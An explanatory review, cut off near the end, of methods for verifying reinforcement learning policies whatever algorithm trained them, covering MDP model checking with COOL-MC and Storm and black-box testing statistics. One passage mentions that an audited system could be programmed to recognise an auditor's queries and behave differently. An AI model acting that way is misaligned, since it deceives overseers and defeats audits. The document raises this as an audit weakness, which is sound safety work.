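# Verifying learned policies regardless of the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained them

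## Policies, training algorithms and kinds of access

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training software to make sequences of decisions. The software, called an *agent*, acts in an *environment*, receives a number called a *reward* after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Training produces a *policy*, usually a neural network, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Verifying a policy means determining, after training, whether it meets a stated safety requirement, such as that a robot never drives into an obstacle it could have avoided.

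Different training algorithms can produce policies that look equally good. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used three algorithms to train controllers for a small wheeled robot. They kept 780 policies, 260 from each algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training. An inspector could check which of these policies are safe without knowing how each was trained by using an *algorithm-agnostic* method, which applies to a policy whatever training algorithm produced it.

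### Environments and policies

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function Tr(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) also attaches labels to states, such as "collision", so that a safety requirement can refer to them.

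A policy determines how actions are chosen in each state of an MDP. A *deterministic* policy always selects the same action in the same state. A *stochastic* policy assigns each action a probability, π(a|s), and samples an action according to these probabilities. Applying a policy to an MDP produces the *induced Markov chain*, which has only states and transition probabilities, with no choice of action left.

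Whether a policy is deterministic or stochastic can change the result of a safety check. Gross and Spieker trained a network on a simplified version of the arcade game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, and computed the probability that the player ever collides with one. The probability was 0 when the policy always took the network's most probable action, and 1 when it drew actions from the network's probabilities. The requirement has no time limit, so even a small recurring chance of a bad move can make an eventual collision certain. A policy therefore includes both the network and the rule that turns its output into an action.

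A policy is *memoryless* if it chooses actions from the current observation alone. This is enough when the observation reveals the whole state, as in an MDP. A robot with distance sensors but no map observes only part of its surroundings, and may do better if it remembers where it has been. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, represents memory as an internal state z, which the agent updates after each action and observation. The policy then chooses actions based on z.

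### Three families of training algorithm

Algorithms in every family are designed to maximize the expected total reward. Most multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

Value-based algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Standard Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that err upwards, so the values inflate. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reduced the problem with Double DQN, or DDQN, whose target is

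r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a; θ); θ⁻).

In DDQN, the current weights θ pick the next action, and an older copy of the weights, θ⁻, estimates its value. Despite the name, DDQN directly trains only one value function, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some overestimation persists. The trained network outputs one number per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest number. The policy does not use the older copy of the weights or the store of past experience from training. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all the values are too high by the same amount, the policy is unchanged because the actions keep the same ranking. A checker can therefore rely on the ranking without trusting the numbers as forecasts of reward. The network that van Hasselt and colleagues use for Atari games takes the last four screen frames as input, so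 each observation contains a short, fixed memory.

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly and need no estimate of value. The classic example is Reinforce, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks with random outputs. After each trial, every weight w changes by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln g/∂w,

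where g is the probability of the output that the network happened to produce, α is a learning rate, r is the reward and b is an optional baseline. If the reward beats the baseline, that output becomes more probable next time; if it falls short, less probable. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward, though any single update may not. In the version for tasks with many steps, the derivative terms add up over an episode and one reward at the end scales the total. Reinforce leaves behind a network that outputs action probabilities. With no baseline there is not even a by-product that predicts reward.

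Actor-critic algorithms combine the two approaches. A *critic* learns how much reward to expect from each state, and an *actor*, which is the policy, learns from the critic's estimates. In Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the current policy runs for a number of steps. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* Â for each action, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted. With ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

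min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â).

The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more probable than at the start of the round, which discourages destructively large changes. PPO produces a stochastic actor and a critic, and the finished policy can run without the critic. In Schulman and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the actor outputs the mean of a bell curve over continuous movements rather than a list of probabilities.

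These networks' outputs mean different things, but each network, together with its rule for selecting an action, maps observations to actions. Amir and colleagues could therefore give all 780 policies the same form: nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target), two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and three outputs for forward, left and right. They made every policy deterministic. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, from 52 *seeds* (the random starting values of training runs), with five policies saved at different stages of each run. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an analysis of AI auditing, Cen and Alur (2024) stress that the same training procedure can yield many models, with no guarantee that they behave alike.

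### Why a high reward does not establish safety

Expected reward is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. Amir and colleagues' robot received a final reward of +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. Counting only these final rewards, a policy that reaches the target in 98 runs out of 100 and collides in the other two would average 0.96. A policy that reaches the target in 96 runs and never collides would have the same average. A heavier penalty for collisions would separate the two policies, but the result would still be an average, in which enough successes can offset a collision.

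Some requirements are also hard to express as a reward. Gross and Spieker trained a PPO policy on Freeway, a game in which a chicken earns one point for crossing a busy road. Its reward averaged 0.78 over a window of 100 training episodes. When they analysed the trained policy against an exact model of the game, the probability of a safe crossing was 0.7. The gap may come only from sampling noise and changes to the policy during training. More importantly, the analysis showed that the chicken, having entered the road, was certain to go back to its starting position at some point. The reward doesn't reflect this because it counts only crossings.

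Verification is also difficult because a policy's actions affect which situations it encounters later. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can compound, so a policy that withstands disturbances at every step may still reach an unsafe state after a long run. Average reward may not reveal this, because it covers only the runs that took place.

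### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means running the policy in a selection of situations and recording what happens. *Falsification* is a deliberate search for failures, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) defines as finding any input that makes the system fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also describes two harder tasks: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a failure in any of these ways proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out failures in situations it didn't cover.

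*Verification* aims to determine whether a requirement holds for every case in a stated set. In Amir and colleagues' formulation, the verifier receives a trained network N, a condition P that limits the inputs, and a condition Q that describes the *unwanted* output. It then searches for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If one exists, the verifier returns it as a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which the requirement fails. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input that satisfies P. In their toy network, where the requirement is that the output always stays below 7, a verifier can return the input (0, 2), for which the output is 22. For the robot, P might describe all sensor readings with an obstacle straight ahead and a free path to one side, and Q the choice to drive forward.

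Such a query covers one decision. Marzari and colleagues call it step-wise, and contrast it with multi-step verification, which covers sequences of states and so needs some account of how the environment responds. If a requirement is probabilistic, for example that collisions occur in fewer than 1% of runs, a single collision doesn't refute it, and the verifier has to compute or bound the probability.

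A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since one that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Verifiers that give up completeness more commonly compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, along with some it can't. If the whole set is safe, so is the network. If the set includes unsafe outputs, the network may still be safe, because those may be outputs it can't produce.

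Definitions of soundness differ on whether false alarms can make a verifier unsound, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a verifier that raises false alarms as sound but incomplete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, so a verifier that presented a false alarm as a counterexample would be unsound.

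### What a checker has to work with

*Outputs-only* access, also known as black-box access, lets the checker submit inputs and see the policy's outputs, but nothing else. *Weight access* adds the network's parameters and internal activations. The *training record* is the data, rewards, code, earlier checkpoints and logs from training. An *environment model* is a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions, here an MDP. Because it describes the world rather than the policy, a developer who hands over everything about the policy may still not have one.

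Terms for these kinds of access vary too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for access to weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" for access to source code, training data and documentation. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure in white-box access. "Outputs" is also ambiguous for a stochastic policy, because it can mean the action drawn or the probability of each action. Gross and Spieker's calculation uses the probabilities, and Casper and colleagues class access to these as grey-box. A checker who saw only the actions could estimate the probabilities from repeated queries, but the result would no longer be exact.

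Algorithm-agnostic and black-box are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. According to Cen and Alur, one advantage of black-box audits is that an auditor can keep the same test when the developer changes the training pipeline. But a method that depends on the weights can also have this advantage. Amir and colleagues' verifier reads every parameter of the network, so it is not black-box, yet it is algorithm-agnostic because DDQN, Reinforce and PPO policies are all networks of the same type by the time it runs.

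It is not *architecture-agnostic* either. An architecture-agnostic method only queries the policy, so it works whatever the policy's internal form. Gross and Spieker's method is one example, and the number of layers and neurons makes no difference to it. However, it requires a policy without memory and an MDP with discrete states and actions. It needs a great deal of knowledge about the environment, even though it needs little from the policy.

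Even a check that only queries a network for its outputs can depend on the training algorithm. For example, a check that treats the outputs as predictions of reward would make sense for a network trained with DDQN but not for one trained with Reinforce, whose outputs are probabilities.

Four views of how to check a policy differ in what they require.

| View | Outputs | Weights | Training record | Environment model |
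|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished policy against a model of its environment | Yes, including probabilities if the policy is stochastic | No | No | Yes |
| Test observed behaviour alone | Yes | No | No | No, but the policy needs a simulator or real setting to run in |
| Analyse the policy's network | Yes, computed from the weights | Yes | No | Only for requirements that span several steps |
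| Include the training process in the evidence | Yes, to check the finished policy | Sometimes | Yes | Not necessarily |

These views differ on three questions. Does the training record contain evidence about a policy's safety that no examination of the finished policy could provide? What can a checker miss by seeing only the policy's outputs? And how useful is a guarantee if the environment model is wrong, or if the policy has memory but the method assumes it has none?

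## The case for checking the finished policy against a model of its environment

If a trained policy no longer changes, and a model of its environment gives the probability of every possible next state, then the policy and model together determine the probability of a collision or any other failure. A checker who can calculate this probability doesn't need to know which algorithm trained the policy.

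### Why the training algorithm drops out

The argument has four steps:

1. A finished policy without memory is a fixed function, which gives the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state.
2. The environment model contains the probability Tr(s, a, s′) of every transition.
3. Together, these numbers determine the induced Markov chain, since the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on which actions the policy picks and where those actions lead.
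4. The chain and its starting state determine the probability of any event that depends only on which states occur and in what order. Failure is an event of this type.

Two policies with the same action probabilities in every state they can reach therefore have the same failure probability, even if one was trained with PPO and the other with Reinforce. The training algorithm affects the result only by shaping π, which the checker already has.

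The conclusion follows mathematically from the assumptions, so one can dispute only the assumptions or how much the conclusion covers. The argument fails if the policy has memory or the environment model is inaccurate. The conclusion also covers only exact answers. Facts about training could still be useful evidence if the chain is too large to analyse or nobody trusts the model.

The assumption that the policy is a fixed function applies to everything between the state and the action that takes effect. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked language models that played simple games. The policy they checked consisted of the language model, the code that turned each state into a written prompt, and the code that turned the reply into a move. Their results hold for that combination, so rewording the prompt would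 require a new check.

The argument applies even to policies that were never trained. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two large language models write the numerical weights of small policy networks directly from a description of the task. This involved no gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights by which networks normally learn. The verifier checked these networks the same way it checks trained ones. In all 18 runs across three environments, the first complete network achieved the best probability that any policy could achieve for the required property. Gross also points out that reordering a network's neurons, or rescaling its weights without changing its outputs, doesn't change the verdict, because the check depends only on the function the network computes.

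Checking a policy against a model of its environment can catch failures that simpler measures of quality miss, because a policy can make the right decision almost everywhere and still be unsafe if its few mistakes fall in the wrong states. In one of Gross's runs, a language model edited the network controlling a taxi-like vehicle until it agreed with 98.4% of a list of optimal actions, but the edited network still violated a requirement on the vehicle's fuel reserve. One round of feedback from the verifier repaired it.

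### What follows in practice

A developer who switches from DDQN to PPO can keep the same verifier, environment model and requirements. A retrained policy goes through the same check as the previous one, so the developer can compare the two results directly. The developer can also check saved versions of the policy during training and stop when one meets the requirements.

The check applies to the policy that will run, which can differ from the one that produced the training statistics. In *COOL-MC*, which introduced a verification tool of the same name, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained a policy for Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a frisbee. The policy's best average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.56, meaning that it reached the frisbee in 56% of them. The finished policy had only an 18% chance of ever falling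 into the water. Part of the gap is probably due to exploration, since the training algorithm was still choosing at least 10% of moves at random.

The check also helps regulators and customers, who may not know how a company trained its policy, or may be dealing with a company that keeps this secret. They don't need the reward function either, as Gross notes in the study of networks written by language models. But the company must answer queries about any state the check reaches and, if the policy is stochastic, reveal its action probabilities. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb could not get action probabilities from Ollama, a program for running open language models locally, because it did not give access to the probabilities of the next word or word fragment. They fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always produced the same reply, and checked the resulting deterministic policy instead.

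Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they cover one step or many, and how strong a guarantee they give. Researchers who survey the field don't treat the training algorithm as a basic distinction between methods.

### How COOL-MC builds and checks the chain

COOL-MC connects a policy to Storm, a *model checker*, which is a program that determines whether a mathematical model has a given property. Storm specialises in probabilistic models and can also work without a learned policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can extract a policy from an MDP.

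The user of COOL-MC supplies a policy, an MDP and a requirement. The user writes the MDP in PRISM, a language in which each command has a condition, an action and a list of outcomes with their probabilities. For example, a command might specify that if a machine is in good condition and its owner does nothing, the machine stays in good condition with probability 0.9 and deteriorates with probability 0.1.

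A short PRISM file can describe a huge number of states, because every added variable multiplies the number of combinations. COOL-MC tries to avoid building them all. It begins at the initial state and does the following:

1. It queries the policy for its choice in the current state.
2. It finds every state that could come next, according to the MDP.
3. It adds these states to the chain, along with the probabilities of reaching them.
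4. It repeats the process for each new state, skipping any that cannot affect the requirement, until no unexplored states remain.

The 2022 version follows a single action from each state. If the policy is stochastic, it follows the most probable action and ignores the rest. Gross and Spieker removed this simplification in 2024. Their version follows every action whose probability is above zero, and calculates the chain's transition probabilities as

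P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) Tr(s, a, s′).

For each action, the formula multiplies the chance that the policy picks it by the chance that it leads to s′. It then adds up the results for all actions. If the policy is deterministic, only one term is left.

The user states the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which sets limits on the probability of certain sequences of states. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so P<0.01(◇ collision) requires the probability of ever colliding to be below 1%. The symbol U means "until" and ¬ means "not", so P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires a probability of at least 99% that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. Adding a time limit, as in ◇≤200, changes "eventually" to "within 200 steps". The user can also have Storm compute the probability itself by writing P=?(◇ collision).

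To find the probability of eventually reaching a bad state, let x(s) be that probability when starting from state s. It is 1 if s is already bad, and 0 if no bad state is reachable from s. In every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′), summed over all next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state, and the value of x at the initial state is the answer. Storm solves such problems numerically, so its answers are exact except for a small numerical error. A simulation would only estimate the probability from a sample of runs.

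COOL-MC can also handle uncertainty about what the policy will observe. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool assumes that at each of these levels, the taxi might take any action the policy would choose at 8, 9 or 10. This leaves some choices open, so the result is a smaller MDP rather than a chain, and Storm computes the best and worst cases.

### A worked example

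In a simple example, a vehicle can drive fast or slowly. If it drives fast, it reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. If it drives slowly, it reaches its goal with probability 0.5, stays where it is with probability 0.49, and crashes with probability 0.01. The policy picks "fast" with probability 0.2 and "slow" with probability 0.8, and the trip ends when the vehicle crashes or reaches its goal.

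The formula for the chain gives these probabilities for a single step:

- crash: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028
- stay: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.392
- goal: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Let x be the probability that the vehicle ever crashes. It can crash immediately, with probability 0.028, or stay put, with probability 0.392, and face the same risk again, so x = 0.028 + 0.392x. Solving for x gives 0.028/0.608, or about 0.046.

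If the checker follows only the most probable action, it checks a vehicle that always drives slowly. The equation becomes x = 0.01 + 0.49x, which gives a crash probability of 0.01/0.51, or about 0.020. This is less than half the risk of the actual policy. If the requirement were P<0.03(◇ crash), the shortcut would approve a policy that violates it, so the shortcut is unsound for stochastic policies.

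Storm could also analyse the MDP without a policy. The crash probability would then range from 0.020, for always driving slowly, to 0.1, for always driving fast. Every policy would meet a limit of 0.15, so the checker would not need to query any of them. With a limit of 0.03, some policies would pass and others would fail, so the checker would have to query the policy being verified.

The calculation is the same whether the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 came from Reinforce or PPO. A DDQN policy would always take the same action, and if that action were "slow", the exact answer would be 0.020.

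### Results on three games

Gross and Spieker tested the full method on Freeway and Crazy Climber, the simplified arcade games described earlier, and on Avoidance, in which an agent on a grid must dodge two moving obstacles. For each query, they compared three checks: one that followed only the policy's most probable action, one that followed every action weighted by its probability under the policy, and one that analysed the whole MDP without the policy. Each entry gives the number of states, the total time and the resulting probability.

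| Query | Most probable action only | Every action, weighted | Whole MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross safely | 123 states, 2.5 s, 0.7 | 496 states, 11 s, 0.7 | 496 states, 0.06 s, 1.0 |
| Freeway: go back to the start after entering the road | 21 states, 0.5 s, 1.0 | 272 states, 6 s, 1.0 | 272 states, 0.07 s, 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 states, 146 s, 0.0 | 40,960 states, 1,313 s, 1.0 | 40,960 states, 0.4 s, 1.0 |
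| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | 625 states, 1.5 s, 0.84 | 15,625 states, 1,325 s, 0.84 | 15,625 states, 2.0 s, 1.0 |

The shortcut gave the same result as the full check in every row except Crazy Climber, where it covered only a fifth of the states and missed the collisions that follow from the policy's less likely moves. A developer could not have told from the shortcut's output alone that Crazy Climber was different from the other games.

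In all four rows of the table, the chain for the stochastic policy has exactly as many states as the full model, even though building only the states that the policy can reach is supposed to keep the chain smaller. Gross and Spieker write that the full model has more states and transitions than the alternatives, but their figures support this only for transitions, which fell by 28% to 42%.

This is probably because networks of this type usually compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. A policy that might take any action in any state can reach every state the environment allows. The number of transitions can still fall, because the chain merges actions that lead to the same next state into one transition.

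The full check was also much slower than the analysis of the whole MDP. For Avoidance, it took about 22 minutes rather than two seconds, nearly all of it spent building the chain, which requires querying the network in every state. The extra time is worthwhile because the faster analysis considers all possible policies rather than the trained one specifically. For Crazy Climber, its result of 1.0 means that the highest collision probability over all policies is 1, which would be true even if the trained policy never collided. For Freeway, it shows only that some policy could achieve a perfect crossing record.

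### When the chain is smaller than the model

Deterministic policies can shrink the model much more. In the 2022 experiments, where every policy took one action per state, Gross and colleagues reduced a taxi model from 8,576 states to 252 and a stock-trading model from 14,760 to 130. In a version of the collision-avoidance game on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain induced by the policy still had a million states, but only 29 million transitions. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build it, and Storm then checked it in under four minutes. On a 12 × 12 grid, COOL-MC built the chain but the check failed.

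The largest reduction comes from *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025), which extends the method to games in which several policies take turns. A wrapper reads the state to find whose turn it is and queries that player's policy, so the group of policies behaves like a single one. In a simplified Pokémon battle, starting near the end, the full model exceeded 31 million states and exhausted the computer's memory. The chain for the trained players had 6,720 states, and the check took less than seven minutes. It showed that one player would use its last healing potion with probability 0.65. For an entire battle, however, even the chain was too large for the method to finish within 24 hours.

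A deterministic policy doesn't always reduce the number of states, though. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both the full model and the chain had 717 states, although the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The model starts by drawing a patient at random from a distribution of hospital admissions, so the starting points cover many clinical conditions whatever the policy does.

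The training algorithm therefore indirectly affects how much computation the check takes, but not the result for a given policy. A DDQN policy takes a single action in each state, so it often reaches only a small part of the model, while a Reinforce or PPO policy that samples its actions may be able to reach every state. A developer can shrink the chain by making such a policy deterministic, so that it always takes the most probable action, but the result then applies only if the deployed system does the same.

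### Comparing a policy with the best possible one

Training a neural network may still be useful when Storm can analyse the whole MDP and compute an optimal policy for a PCTL property. In the sepsis study, Gross argues that the computed policy is tied to the numbered states of one particular MDP, while a network takes a description of the patient as input and might generalise to patients outside the model. For larger MDPs, computing an optimal policy may be infeasible, whereas checking a single trained policy may still be possible.

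When the full analysis is possible, it provides a useful standard of comparison. In the sepsis model, policies can achieve survival probabilities from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained policy achieved 0.8751. About 12.5% of its patients die, but no other policy would do better within this model. This is weak evidence about PPO because the policy first learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, and during its later PPO training, a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one.

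The comparison with the optimum was less favourable in a study of bridge maintenance by Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*. The model contains three bridges, each with a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), over a period of 20 years. All three start with a rating between 7 and 9. Every year, the policy chooses one of four options for each bridge:

- do nothing, at no cost
- minor maintenance, which costs 1 unit
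- major maintenance, which costs 2 units
- replacement, which costs 4 units

The bridges share a budget of 10 units, which is renewed every four years. Replacing all three at once would cost 12, so a full budget covers 63 of the 64 possible combinations. Each year without a failure earns a reward, minus a deduction for that year's spending. The episode ends if any bridge fails.

Gross trained one policy with PPO for 10,000 episodes, using a single seed, and checked it as a deterministic policy. The probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years was 3.55%. To compute this, COOL-MC built a chain of 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions in under a minute. The chain contained 18% of the full model's 156,579 states and less than 0.5% of its about 51 million transitions. The share of transitions is so small because the policy picks only one of up to 63 combinations in each state.

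The analysis of the full model showed that a failure probability of 0 is achievable. Gross describes the policy's 3.55% as slightly above this minimum, but it means that about one network in 28 would lose a bridge within 20 years, while the safest policy would lose none. PPO may not have failed at the task it was given, because the reward also favoured low spending, and a policy that accepts a small risk of failure to save money might score well. The check measures how far the policy is from the safest possible one, but it doesn't show whether the reward or the training caused the gap. Gross looked for flaws in the policy by altering its inputs and repeating the check.

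For the same policy, the probability that at least one bridge reaches a critical condition (a rating of 2 or lower) was 11.9%, and the probability of ever using up the budget was about 1.2 in a million. A simulation would need about 850,000 runs on average to see the budget run out once, while COOL-MC and Storm computed the probability in about a minute. These figures are not forecasts for real bridges, because Gross constructed the model's deterioration rates rather than estimating them from inspection data.

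### How well the experiments support the claim of generality

Gross and Spieker claim that their method works for memoryless policies trained with any algorithm. The mathematical argument supports this claim, but their experiments add little support because every policy in the paper was trained with PPO, using the same seed and learning rate.

Gross and Spieker also write that their method can verify networks of any size because it doesn't depend on the training algorithm. This doesn't follow, since Amir and colleagues' verifier is also algorithm-agnostic but has to read every parameter. Network size doesn't matter to Gross and Spieker's method because it is architecture-agnostic, although the number of states and transitions still limits what it can check.

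Other papers in this line of work also rely on a single learning algorithm each. The 2022 version of COOL-MC supported four learning methods, including deep Q-learning and Reinforce, but Gross and colleagues trained every policy in their experiments with deep Q-learning. In the 2025 paper on turn-based games, Gross also describes the method as independent of the learning algorithm, but the listed training settings, such as a store of past experience and a periodically updated copy of the network, are typical of deep Q-learning. The bridge study used PPO, as did a study of blood-platelet stocks also titled *COOL-MC* (2026).

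Across these studies, Storm has checked chains from deep Q-learning, from PPO and from networks whose weights a language model wrote. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds policies trained with a version of Reinforce for quantum computers. The tasks differ from study to study, so the results can't be used to rank the algorithms. Dennis Gross wrote or co-wrote most of these papers, and they rely on the same tool, so they provide little independent confirmation that it works correctly.

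Testing the tool with several algorithms would be useful mainly for checking that it reads each policy correctly. The mathematics guarantees the right answer only if it does. For example, if the tool treated a DDQN network's value estimates as action probabilities, Storm would compute a precise answer for a policy other than the trained one.

Among these papers, the study of language models by Gross and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They applied the same check to language models and to policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, using the same environments and safety properties, and found that the language models generally did worse. However, they did not compare one reinforcement learning algorithm with another.

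## The case for testing observed behaviour alone

Model checking needs a complete MDP of the environment, and nobody can write one for a busy road. Testing observed behaviour requires only an executable copy of the policy, an environment to run it in, and a rule for deciding whether a run failed. A simulator is enough if it can produce a next state on request, even if it can't list every possible next state.

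Testing only a system's outputs works whatever its training algorithm or architecture. It applies to policies with memory, robots with continuous movements, and software that was never trained. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner picks paths using a hierarchy of rules, refines them by numerical optimisation, and includes safety overrides. The researchers exchanged messages with the unmodified software, so their tests covered the whole planner, including the overrides. Checking one network inside such a system would miss them.

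Network size is another reason to test only observed behaviour. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for formal analysis of their weights. A tester may therefore treat such a network as a black box even when the weights are available.

### Why black-box access is the minimum for an audit

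Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the trained model. They conclude that an auditor should get at least black-box access to the trained model, because the other three do not determine which model training produced.

The training procedure can still reveal a bad design decision. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking of posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the ranking objective might have questioned it early, but would have had to query the finished system to find out what it did with posts.

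Cen and Alur also give several practical reasons. The company doesn't have to hand over weights, code or personal data. The auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and can use one standard test for many systems if their inputs and outputs have the same form. The test is also easy to repeat. A comparable audit of human hiring, by contrast, would require every recruiter to assess the same applications, and recruiters who knew about the audit could hide their real preferences.

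Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A company could give the auditor a different version of the system, or program the system to recognise the auditor's queries, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work. A customer who tests the same copy it will later run at least rules out being given a different version. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, for instance when a court needs to know what the developers intended.

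Customers may only be able to test a policy's observed behaviour. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators that buy control policies for radio networks from several vendors. To protect their intellectual property, vendors may deliver a policy as a sealed program or a remote service. The operator then has to accept or reject it without seeing the weights or the reward function.

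### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it gets through n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that this probability is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A policy with a failure rate of p or higher would pass such a test at most one time in 20, so if the policy passes, the tester can exclude that failure rate at 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, the formula gives 2.9957/0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so n is roughly 3/p.

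| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 47 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 46 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 39 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4.5 years |

The times assume that trials happen one after another, at the pace of Warner and colleagues' random tests of the truck, which took about 26 hours for 2,000 simulated runs. A tester with many computers could finish much sooner but would still have to run all three million trials.

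The formula doesn't contain the number of states or the size of the network, so a policy for a crowded junction needs no more trials than a policy for a small grid. Testing is weaker for rare failures, because ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The 95% confidence level describes the test rather than the policy. Of 100 policies that each fail in exactly 0.1% of trials, about five would complete 2,995 trials without failing. A developer who keeps submitting new versions until one passes will therefore eventually get a bad policy through. Cen and Alur acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet handle repeated audits.

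Demanding a perfect record also means rejecting many good policies. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.036% per run for a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot. That is well below a limit of 0.1%, but the policy would have only a 34% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

The tester can tolerate some failures by running more trials. After k failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

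Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which is the formula for failure-free trials. To exclude a rate of 0.1% after one failure, the tester needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995.

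All these calculations presume that the policy is unsafe until the trials show otherwise. Cen and Alur, who treat audits as statistical hypothesis tests, explain that an auditor could instead presume compliance, and that the choice determines who benefits when evidence is scarce. A policy that fails in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure, and an auditor who presumes compliance would then have no reason to reject it. Under that presumption, the developer does best by allowing as few trials as possible, whereas under a presumption of non-compliance the developer has to keep supplying evidence. Cen and Alur criticise a New York City law on hiring software because its rules ask for "statistically significant" bias audits but don't specify the presumption.

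### What the trials have to be like

The trial-count bound holds only if the trials are independent, the policy stays the same, and conditions occur in testing as often as they will in use.

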